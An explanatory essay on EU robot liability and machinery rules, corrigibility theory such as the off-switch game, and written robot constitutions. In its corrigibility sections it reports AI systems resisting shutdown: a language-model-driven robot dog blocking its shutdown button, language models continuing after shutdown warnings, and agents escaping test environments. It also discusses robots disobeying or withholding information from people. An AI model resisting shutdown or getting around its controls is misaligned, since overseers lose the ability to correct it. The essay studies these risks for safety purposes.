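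Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, an injured person would have to prove the damage and its link to the robot's harmful behaviour, but not that anyone was careless. The alternative would place responsibility on whoever was best able to reduce the risk. Either way, makers would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a fund would cover damage by uninsured robots.

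Members also suggested that the longer someone had trained a robot, the more responsibility that person should bear. This would be hard to apply today, when one company may train the AI model, another may build the body, and a customer may add more training. Training time is also an unreliable measure of responsibility, because careless training can do more damage than careful training even if it is much shorter.

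### The dispute over electronic persons

The resolution's most controversial idea was that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", each legally responsible for making good any damage it caused. This was one of six options that members asked the Commission to study. For the time being, the resolution left responsibility with humans.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts from 14 EU countries objected to the proposed status in an open letter to the Commission. Euronews (2018) quotes them as calling it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, wrote the letter, as she explains in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*. It had 257 signatories by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), which is run by Utrecht University researchers.

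The experts rejected three models for the new status. If robots had the status of natural persons, they might acquire rights that conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. Robots could not have the status of companies either, because a company has people who represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine reported. The third model was the trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another. The argument about human rights is weak, because companies already have some legal rights without people losing theirs, and lawmakers could give a robot duties and few rights.

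The experts' more serious objection was practical. They argued that the new status would let manufacturers escape liability, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018). A robot owns nothing, so a victim who won a judgment against it could collect only what other people had paid into its fund. If the fund held €100,000 and the robot did €1 million of damage, the victim would lose €900,000 unless the law still allowed a claim against the maker. The Parliament had partly anticipated this problem. It opposed limiting compensation for personal injury just because a robot had caused the injury, but it did consider limiting the liability of makers who paid into a fund.

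The Parliament itself gave up the idea in 2020, when it stated that AI systems have no legal personality. Its other proposals had mixed results.

| Proposal in 2017 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Dropped |
| EU register of advanced robots | Dropped, though makers must mark machines with a model name and any serial number |
| Robotics agency | None, though the EU's AI Office supervises some AI systems |
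| Code of conduct for engineers | Never binding |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund | No EU-wide scheme for robots |
| Liability without proof of fault | Extended to software by a 2024 directive, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Black box | A narrower duty to record safety decisions, from January 2027 |
| Human control at all times | A duty to keep learning machines open to correction, from January 2027 |

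The Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Three duties for machines that learn

The last two duties in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including any a company builds for its own use, so a carmaker that used its own humanoids in a European plant would have to comply. Road vehicles such as robotaxis come under other laws. Before a machine goes on sale or into use, its maker must assess the risks, complete a conformity assessment (a check that the machine meets the legal requirements) and sign a declaration taking responsibility for the result.

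Three of the requirements apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". First, such a system must not make the machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", both of which the maker defines. A movement space is fairly easy to define and enforce, for example with a map that the robot can't leave. A task is harder to define and enforce, especially for a robot that takes spoken instructions. If the maker defines the task as "helping in the warehouse", hardly any action falls outside it.

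The maker must also enable the "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" and keep the data for a year. This covers only software that performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone comes close. If an ordinary control model made the robot throw a box at a worker and the safety software did not detect it, the required record might contain little to explain what happened. The Parliament's black box would have recorded everything the robot did. The regulation provides for these records exclusively so that makers can prove compliance to national authorities, so an injured worker would need some other legal route to them.

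Finally, it must be possible "at all times to correct" the machine to keep it safe. An engineer can correct ordinary software by changing the faulty instruction, but a learned model has no such instruction to edit, and retraining it to remove one fault may introduce another. The surest way to correct it is probably to keep an earlier, tested version that can be restored quickly.

Another rule, perhaps more important than any of these, forbids both the machine and its operators from changing its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot may therefore learn a better route but must not learn to ignore its speed limit.

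The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or any behaviour that a machine learned from data, even if the maker froze the model before sale. The narrower reading fits the wording better, since "evolving" suggests continuing change. But it would let a maker avoid these duties by freezing the model and sending out a retrained one every month, which could change the robot's behaviour just as much.

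### Which safety systems need an outside check

For most machines, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a national government has approved for the work. Two of the six involve machine learning. One is separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour. The other is machines with a safety system of this kind built in, though the notified body has to examine only that system.

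Suppose two robots use the same AI model to pick up boxes. One stops when a conventional laser scanner detects something in its path. The other relies on a camera system that continually learns to recognize people. Only the second robot's learning triggers an independent assessment, because it performs a safety function. The first robot's maker must still consider the risk that the picking model will make a bad decision that the scanner doesn't catch, injuring someone.

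### A warehouse robot after sale

Suppose a company sells a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm. The robot chooses its own routes and grips, learns from its work, and receives a new model from its maker every few months.

Before the first sale, the maker has to consider the hazards it can foresee from changes in the robot's behaviour that are part of its intended learning. For example, the maker might expect the robot to learn to take corners faster so that it moves more boxes, and cap its speed with software that learning can't alter. The maker also defines the task as carrying boxes of up to 15 kg and the movement space as three aisles. If the robot later learns to shove pallets aside with its arm, it has gone beyond its task, and the control system should have prevented that.

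In the spring the maker sends an update that helps the robot grip soft parcels. The maker planned for such updates and assessed their risks, so it remains responsible and doesn't have to treat the updated robot as a new machine. It would have to do so after a substantial modification, which is a change that meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine goes on sale or into use.
- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
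- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The added danger calls for new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A year later, the warehouse hires a software firm to install a different model and double the robot's top speed. This quadruples the robot's kinetic energy and roughly quadruples its braking distance. The old scanner's range is now too short, so the firm has to add another scanner and change the safety controls. The change now meets every condition, and the software firm legally becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot. It must assess the risks, prepare the documents, complete the conformity assessment and declare the robot compliant on its sole responsibility. If the warehouse's own engineers had made the change, these duties would fall on the warehouse.

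The last condition leaves a gap. Suppose the new model's only fault is that it weakens the robot's grip, so the robot drops more boxes, and a better gripper would fix this. The risk is higher, but the remedy is neither a guard nor a measure for stability or strength, so the firm does not become the manufacturer. A dealer who installed the same model probably would, because dealers and importers take on the manufacturer's duties whenever their change might affect compliance. It makes little sense for the result to depend on who installed the software.

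If the robot changes only through learning, nobody has modified it, so the original maker remains responsible for compliance. This settles much of what worried the Parliament in 2017. The maker can't avoid this responsibility by pointing out that the robot taught itself, because the maker had a duty to limit what the robot could learn. If the maker discovers that its robots don't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them, and if they are dangerous it must tell the authorities immediately. Liability law separately governs compensation for injured workers.

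### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, would have added a second set of requirements for some of these robots. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a listed product that needs independent assessment. High-risk systems must meet standards for accuracy, human oversight, resistance to attack and training data quality. Machinery was among the listed products to which these rules apply directly, in addition to the products' own safety laws.

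The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a second list, where the AI Act applies mostly through each product's own law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission must now write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must give protection consistent with the AI Act's, including quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

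| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to the AI Act's second list |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its duties for learning machines |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products that stay on the first list, such as medical devices; also the deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

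For about 18 months, learning machines will therefore have to meet the three duties but not the fuller requirements, such as those on training data. Those requirements were originally due to apply to AI in products in August 2027, so the Omnibus delayed them by up to a year.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for automation or convenience doesn't qualify. A model that controls a robot's arm to move boxes would therefore not be high-risk on that ground, even though the arm could break someone's wrist. The general duty to build a safe machine still covers the model, though without the AI Act's more specific requirements.

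### The cost of checks before sale

Industry complained mainly about having to prove the same thing twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology industry association, claimed that moving machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. That is an upper figure from an interested party. Double assessment would have favoured large manufacturers, because they could spread the cost over more robots. If the figure is right, a firm selling 20 robots would have paid €30,000 more for each, and a firm selling 2,000 would have paid €300 more.

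Germany pressed hardest for relief from the existing rules. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called them a "regulatory straightjacket" for industrial AI, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* reported that the dispute over which products to move held up the whole Omnibus, which negotiators had expected to settle in late April. They reached a deal on the night of 6 May.

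Ending the duplication was reasonable, provided the Commission's new requirements are as strict as those they replace. Delay is harder to remove because much of it comes from missing technical standards. Until the missing standards exist, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current ones and the state of science and technology. A large company can pay experts to work out what that means, but a start-up may have to wait.

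The case for independent checks is strongest where standards are missing. A seriously risky type of machine belongs on the list for compulsory independent checks if no standard covers it or if methods for assessing its risk are still uncertain, and both conditions could plausibly apply to safety systems that learn. A fault in shared software also affects every robot that runs it. Cruise's whole fleet, for example, ran the same software as the car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. An assessor who had asked what the car would do with someone underneath it might have found the fault earlier.

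An assessor examines a learning system before sale, but the system may behave differently six months later. The check is therefore most useful if the assessor concentrates on the limits that learning can't change.

### Development, sale and design

The Machinery Regulation does little to slow development. It exempts machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, lets makers show non-compliant machines at trade fairs with a warning sign, and puts no limit on how capable a robot's AI model may be. The Omnibus lets national governments permit tests of high-risk AI in real workplaces before the product is approved. None of these rules resembles the pauses AI companies adopted in 2026.

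European law will probably slow some sales, because a robot with a part that learns to protect people will need an outside body to approve that part before it can go on sale. Nobody can measure the delay yet, because the rules have not begun to apply.

The largest effect should be on design. A maker can avoid the outside assessment of learning systems by letting AI choose routes and grips while a conventional scanner and a fixed speed limit protect people. This is sensible for now, because engineers can calculate a scanner's failure rate much more easily than a learned model's. But a scanner can't tell a person from a pallet, so the robot stops needlessly, and a learned system that could tell them apart would need the outside assessment.

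The regulation requires that a power failure not create a hazard, but walking humanoids fall when they lose power. It doesn't ban them, because a maker who can't meet a requirement with current technology may instead come as close to it as possible. The maker also can't keep safety entirely separate from the balancing software, because the robot needs that software to stop safely. If the software continues to learn in use, there is a good argument that it performs a safety function and needs an independent assessment.

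## Robots designed to accept correction

European law will soon require that people can always correct a learning machine, but a capable machine might resist. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The robots now in car plants have little opportunity to resist. A mature robot would have more, because a machine that can plan a long task can also work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing.

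### Learning what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the problem in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody programmed it to value its survival, but it has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

Developers could write rules of behaviour for robots, but Russell proposed changing the robot's goal instead. Its only purpose would be to satisfy human values. It would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. If someone reached for the off switch, the robot would have evidence that its plan was bad, and its goal would give it a reason to let that person switch it off. Russell conceded that people are irrational and disagree with one another, and that robots should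 not help or imitate the worst of them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. The game has these parts:

- a set of situations, and the actions open to the person and to the robot in each
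- the probability of each next situation, given what both of them do
- a reward that depends on the situation, on both actions and on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes the person's preferences
- starting probabilities for the situation and for θ
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the person knows θ, but both players receive the same reward and try to maximize its expected total. The robot learns the person's tastes without adopting them. If she likes coffee, it learns to bring her coffee without wanting any itself.

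Because the person and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it what she wants. In one example, she can make two items, paperclips or staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a strong preference would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that her preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that only watches people do what they would do without it can therefore misread their preferences.

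### Why it pays to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem of the off switch to one decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities.
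- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

If the person judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring then yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is E[max(U,0)]. Without asking, the robot can expect at most max(E[U],0).

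Whatever U turns out to be, max(U,0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as both E[U] and 0:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

So the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 20p − 10. Deferring to a person who allows every good action and stops every bad one is worth 10p. At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6.

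The robot gains from leaving its off switch connected only because the person uses judgement in deciding when to press it. If lightning triggered the switch at random, it would be just as likely to block good actions as bad ones, and the robot would have no reason to leave it connected.

### People who make mistakes

If the person decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is now worth 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε, which simplifies to 10(p − ε). This is more than 20p − 10, the value of acting without deferring, only if ε is below 1 − p. A robot that acts on a favourable estimate is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it gains by deferring only if the person is wrong less often than the robot.

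| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as a robot matures, because a robot that is surer of its judgement has less to learn from a person. This does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, since a person who errs 5% of the time is better off leaving the decision to a robot that errs 1% of the time. The danger is unjustified confidence, as when a robot puts p at 0.99 but the true figure is 0.6. The robot will then act without asking and earn 2 on average, when deferring to the same person would have earned 5.5.

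High stakes restore much of the robot's incentive to defer. If the bad outcome is −500 instead of −10, a robot that is 99% confident should still defer to anyone who is wrong less than about a third of the time. Designers should therefore care at least as much about whether the robot recognizes a possible disaster as about its general confidence.

Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot very unsure. In simulations with imaginary customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Questions also take people's time. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, consulting a perfect judge is worthwhile at p = 0.9 but not at p = 0.99.

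Their model of human error is optimistic because it assumes that people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. With the model's error parameter set to 5, a person misjudges an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 12% of the time. In practice, people also get important questions wrong. A Waymo car in Austin deferred to people as the theory recommends when it stopped and asked its remote staff whether a school bus had its signals on, but the staff member who responded gave the wrong answer.

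A robot that asks its owner for permission may misunderstand the answer, even if the owner makes no mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a robot assistant that may book an expensive hotel. The robot estimates the booking's value to its owner as anywhere from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the robot mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it would do better to book without asking.

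### Whether a robot should be obedient

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person's orders are sometimes mistaken, a robot that works out what she really wants can serve her better than one that always obeys, but it must sometimes disobey her to do so. As their simulated robot learned more, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were right.

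That result assumes the robot has a good model of what people care about. Suppose a kitchen robot's model covers speed and tidiness but not noise. Its owner tells it to stop the dishwasher because the baby is asleep. Nothing in the model explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and leaves the dishwasher running. In the simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too much, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features in their models obeyed more than they needed to, which is a much safer fault.

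Milli and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking how often its own model would have led it to disobey. If this happens often, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This is good advice, though it implies that uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot safe enough to decide when to obey.

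### Errors in the robot's goal

Before the off-switch game was published, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already doubted, in *Corrigibility*, that uncertainty would be enough. They wanted a corrigible machine to do more than let people switch it off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it should ensure that any machines it builds are corrigible too.

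Uncertainty about its goal helps make a machine accept correction only if what people really want is among the possibilities it considers. In one example, programmers tell a machine to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and the machine is uncertain what produces that satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist if the programmers tried to stop it from drugging people, because their objection isn't evidence about which drug satisfies people more.

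Soares and colleagues also showed why a reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 10 for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down after someone presses a button. It would give up almost 6 to keep anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down earned 15, the robot would have a reason to provoke people into pressing it, perhaps by doing something harmful. At exactly 10, the robot would have no reason to prevent or provoke a press. The researchers knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

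*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests the off-switch result against an ordinary programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50, with even odds, depending on the person's preferences. One robot in ten has a plus sign where the programmers meant a minus, so it values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risky action whatever the person says. Half of these faulty robots cause the −50 outcome, so it happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. The other games can't make up for that, because none is worth more than 2.

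An off switch didn't help as long as the robot could decide whether to obey it, because a faulty robot has no incentive to obey. Carey then made shutdown automatic when ordered, whatever the robot decided. The person could now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeyed, which raised the average to 0.9. But if the robot could avoid the situation in which the switch worked, the disaster returned. When Carey made the robot indifferent to shutdown, it accepted the switch if avoiding it had any downside, but avoided it for even a trivial gain.

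A defender of assistance games can reply that Carey's robot was never uncertain about its own programming, and that a better-designed robot would be. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that no computer can reason over all of it. He prefers a small module that engineers can verify separately. Emergency stops in factories already follow this principle.

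### Robots that know more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a robot may have good reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one version or the other, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code for each combination. Not running it is worth 0.

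| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives her an average of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking, which happens in half the cases, and asks only about the version 2.0 code, her average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4.

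But if the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could approve exactly the right cases, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that a robot able to share everything it has observed can leave the decision to the person without loss. But partial remedies are less reliable. In some games, giving the person more information or letting the two exchange only short messages made the robot defer less.

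A robot may also control what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines actions that give the person less information than another available action would. Garber and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a robot may have a reason to interfere even when its goals are the same as the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged a related gap in their own result. If the robot can get the information it needs from another source, it may disable the off switch, get that information, and then decide for itself.

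### Theory since 2025

Some newer papers show that the off-switch result depends heavily on how a robot reasons. Neth points out that the proof assumes the robot maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is impractical for large problems, so real machines must approximate it. A robot that knows it may update badly can sometimes rationally refuse free information. Designers may also want a robot to give extra weight to the worst case, but such a robot may avoid information that could mislead it.

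*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms one part of the original argument. If people are imperfectly rational, a robot in the model has a reason to keep its off switch only when it is uncertain. The table of error rates shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient.

Others have moved away from learning preferences. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying everything people value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of goals guarantees corrigibility in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. It counts an off switch as working if the robot waits, the person answers "off" and the robot ends up off. The guarantee covers only a machine that has exactly those goals, so Carey's worry about mistakes in programming them still applies.

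*The Oversight Game* (2025) instead examines when to use limited human attention. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), asking too often can do harm. If a robot asks only about doubtful actions, the person knows to be wary whenever it asks. If it asks about every action, she can't tell the doubtful ones from the safe ones and may stop good actions along with bad ones. A factory robot that asked about every part would soon have the same problem.

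In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that machines are as likely to resist shutdown as much of this literature assumes. He discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better when nobody presses it. One of those assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad compares the machine with his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A machine's goals can depend on requests in a similar way. He also argues that designs meant to prevent resistance to shutdown make machines less useful.

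*The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from the opposite view, that a human veto is an obstacle to a machine whatever its goal. But it says the best reply to its own argument is a machine that is properly uncertain about its goal. The two papers disagree about how machines will behave by default, and neither shows that engineers can reliably build a machine with that uncertainty.

### What people have built and tested

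Almost all the results above are theorems or small simulations. The largest test of an assistance game that *The Oversight Game* reports involved AssistanceZero, a program that helps a player in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the player has. Its success shows that the approach can work with far more possible goals than a programmer could list. But the test was about helping a player build something, which is different from letting the player switch the program off.

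Physical robots already use part of the idea. The software in some remotely steered robots estimates what the operator is trying to do and acts on that, because the operator's movements may be imprecise. Milli and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the robot should always assist this way, whereas a robot with a poor model would sometimes do better to follow the operator exactly.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a more direct test of the off switch. A language model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model detected a person pressing the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not end it in simulated trials.

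Other tests used language models without a body. Thorstad describes one in which 13 models solved mathematics problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to carry on in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced such behaviour in the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish the main task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority. This is good evidence against a hidden wish to survive, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a shutdown has to work even when someone has worded the task carelessly.

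These tests don't show whether Russell's design works, because nobody built the models as players in an assistance game. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected value. A model may generate text expressing uncertainty without having the kind of uncertainty the theorem requires.

### Going on without a proof

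People who want development to continue can conclude that engineers can design robots to cooperate. The off-switch result shows that a robot can be useful without having a reason to resist being switched off, and many of the objections concern faults that engineers can look for, such as overconfidence, missing preferences or a wrong sign. Until they find those faults, they can make robots err towards obedience. In 2016 Russell called the problem "feasible but not easy", but he also thought there were probably decades to plan for superintelligent machines, and ten of those years have passed.

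People who want to stop AI development can conclude that no design is proven well enough to justify continuing. Each guarantee depends on assumptions that a real robot may not meet, and a failure could leave people unable to correct the mistake. Soares and colleagues wrote that failing to produce corrigible agents seems reason enough to give up on a project.

In Carey's games, the automatic stop worked until the robot could get around it, which suggests that the choice between these conclusions depends on whether a machine can get around its safeguards. Engineers can put a robot arm to use before anyone solves corrigibility if it has a separate stop circuit that its AI model can't reach. A walking robot is harder because its own software has to bring it safely to a halt, but engineers can still keep people at a distance. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in September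 2026 could already get around barriers. Developers can't rely on a switch or any existing theorem to control systems like those, so the case for pausing until they have a tested way to keep control is much stronger.

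## Written rules and safety tests for the AI models that drive robots

A robot's makers can write rules for it instead of having it learn what people want from their choices. The best-known rules come from *Runaround*, a 1942 science-fiction story by Isaac Asimov. His first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

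These laws fail as engineering rules partly because they don't define harm. A surgeon has to cut a patient to save him, so a robot that took the first law literally would refuse to operate. The ban on inaction could also require it to take away people's cigarettes. The laws also conflict. In the story, people on Mercury send a robot to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. It moves forward to obey the order and backs away to protect itself, so it runs in circles until a person walks into danger and the first law takes precedence.

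In 2009, roboticists complained that engineers had no way to put an English sentence into a robot's program. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) points out that language models have removed this obstacle. A developer can now put the rules in the text that a model receives with every request, though the model may not follow them.

### Where a rule can act

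A vision-language-action model turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Given the latest image and an instruction such as "pick up the sponge", it calculates the next small movement of the arm and gripper. The robot makes that movement, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. The model doesn't have to produce a sentence during this cycle, so there may be nothing to compare with a written rule.

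Many developers therefore add a language model that breaks a broad request into short tasks. Written rules can guide which tasks it chooses, and a second model can check each task or plan against the same rules before the robot moves. Ordinary control software can also enforce limits on force, speed and distance without relying on any AI model's judgement.

### The first robot constitution

Google DeepMind researchers tried all three in offices. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sent wheeled, one-armed robots around four buildings to collect training data. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. More than 20 robots worked at once at the busiest times, and one person usually supervised three to five of them.

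One model described what the robot's camera showed, and a language model proposed tasks under a list of rules that the researchers called a robot constitution. The first rules were Asimov's laws with two changes. The researchers removed the ban on allowing harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little, and put self-protection ahead of obedience, because people might ask for things that would damage the robots. Other rules barred tasks that involved living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and tasks that required two arms or lifting anything heavier than a book.

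A language model then checked the proposed tasks against the constitution. In a sample of 259 tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible, and the check caught 17 of them. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 bad tasks it missed were all meant for human operators controlling the robot remotely, who refused them.

The check did better when the danger was obvious. The researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals, and told the language model to propose harmful tasks such as poking someone with a pen. The check caught 34 of 36 bad tasks. In the same scenes, with an ordinary request and no rules, only 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. Using the constitution for both proposing and checking tasks raised that to 83%, which still left 5 of 30 tasks unsafe or infeasible.

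The researchers supplemented the constitution with other safeguards. The robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, each had an emergency stop button, and a supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier enclosed its workspace. Staff also removed dangerous objects beforehand. AutoRT is therefore good evidence that written rules help a language model choose tasks, but weak evidence that they make a robot safe without supervision. The evidence is even weaker for robots driven by vision-language-action models, because a simple scripted program made about 95% of the attempts. RT-2, the system's vision-language-action model, made 936 attempts and succeeded in fewer than 5% of them.

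### Testing a constitution with questions

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wanted to test rules on situations too dangerous to stage. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as putting a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then described the robot's job and wrote several instructions, some desirable and some not. It also wrote rules against the bad outcomes, and the researchers assembled these rules into constitutions. For a second set of questions, Gemini turned injury reports from American hospitals into short scenarios.

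The resulting collection is called the ASIMOV benchmark. The model must decide whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. Human raters' answers count as correct, so the score is the percentage of answers on which the model agrees with them. Guessing would score about 50%.

In a second version, the researchers told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but to keep following any constitution. They wanted to see how much protection the rules would give if the model itself were compromised. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

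| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal score | Score with values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten automatic amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two short rules about being a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

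The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row, so the fair comparison is with 58.6% for no rules, not 83.6%. Most of the gain over no rules comes from the reversed version. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison there favours constitutions, because a model without one has to answer a vaguer question.

With an ordinary model, the longest constitution added only about 4 points, and two short rules did slightly better. These differences are uncertain because the test questions had only 1,140 human labels, so chance could move a score by about 2 points either way. Picking the best of the 339 constitutions compared also overstates its benefit. A capable model has already learned most of what the rules contain. Long, specific rules are more useful as a safeguard against a bad model, but few people could review a constitution of 300,000 characters.

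A language model amended a rule by inventing a case in which the rule gave the wrong result, then rewriting the rule to cover that case. Amending Asimov's first law this way produced the sensible idea of minimizing harm, which would let a robot operate on a patient. Amendments raised the average score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds of amendments made Asimov's laws worse.

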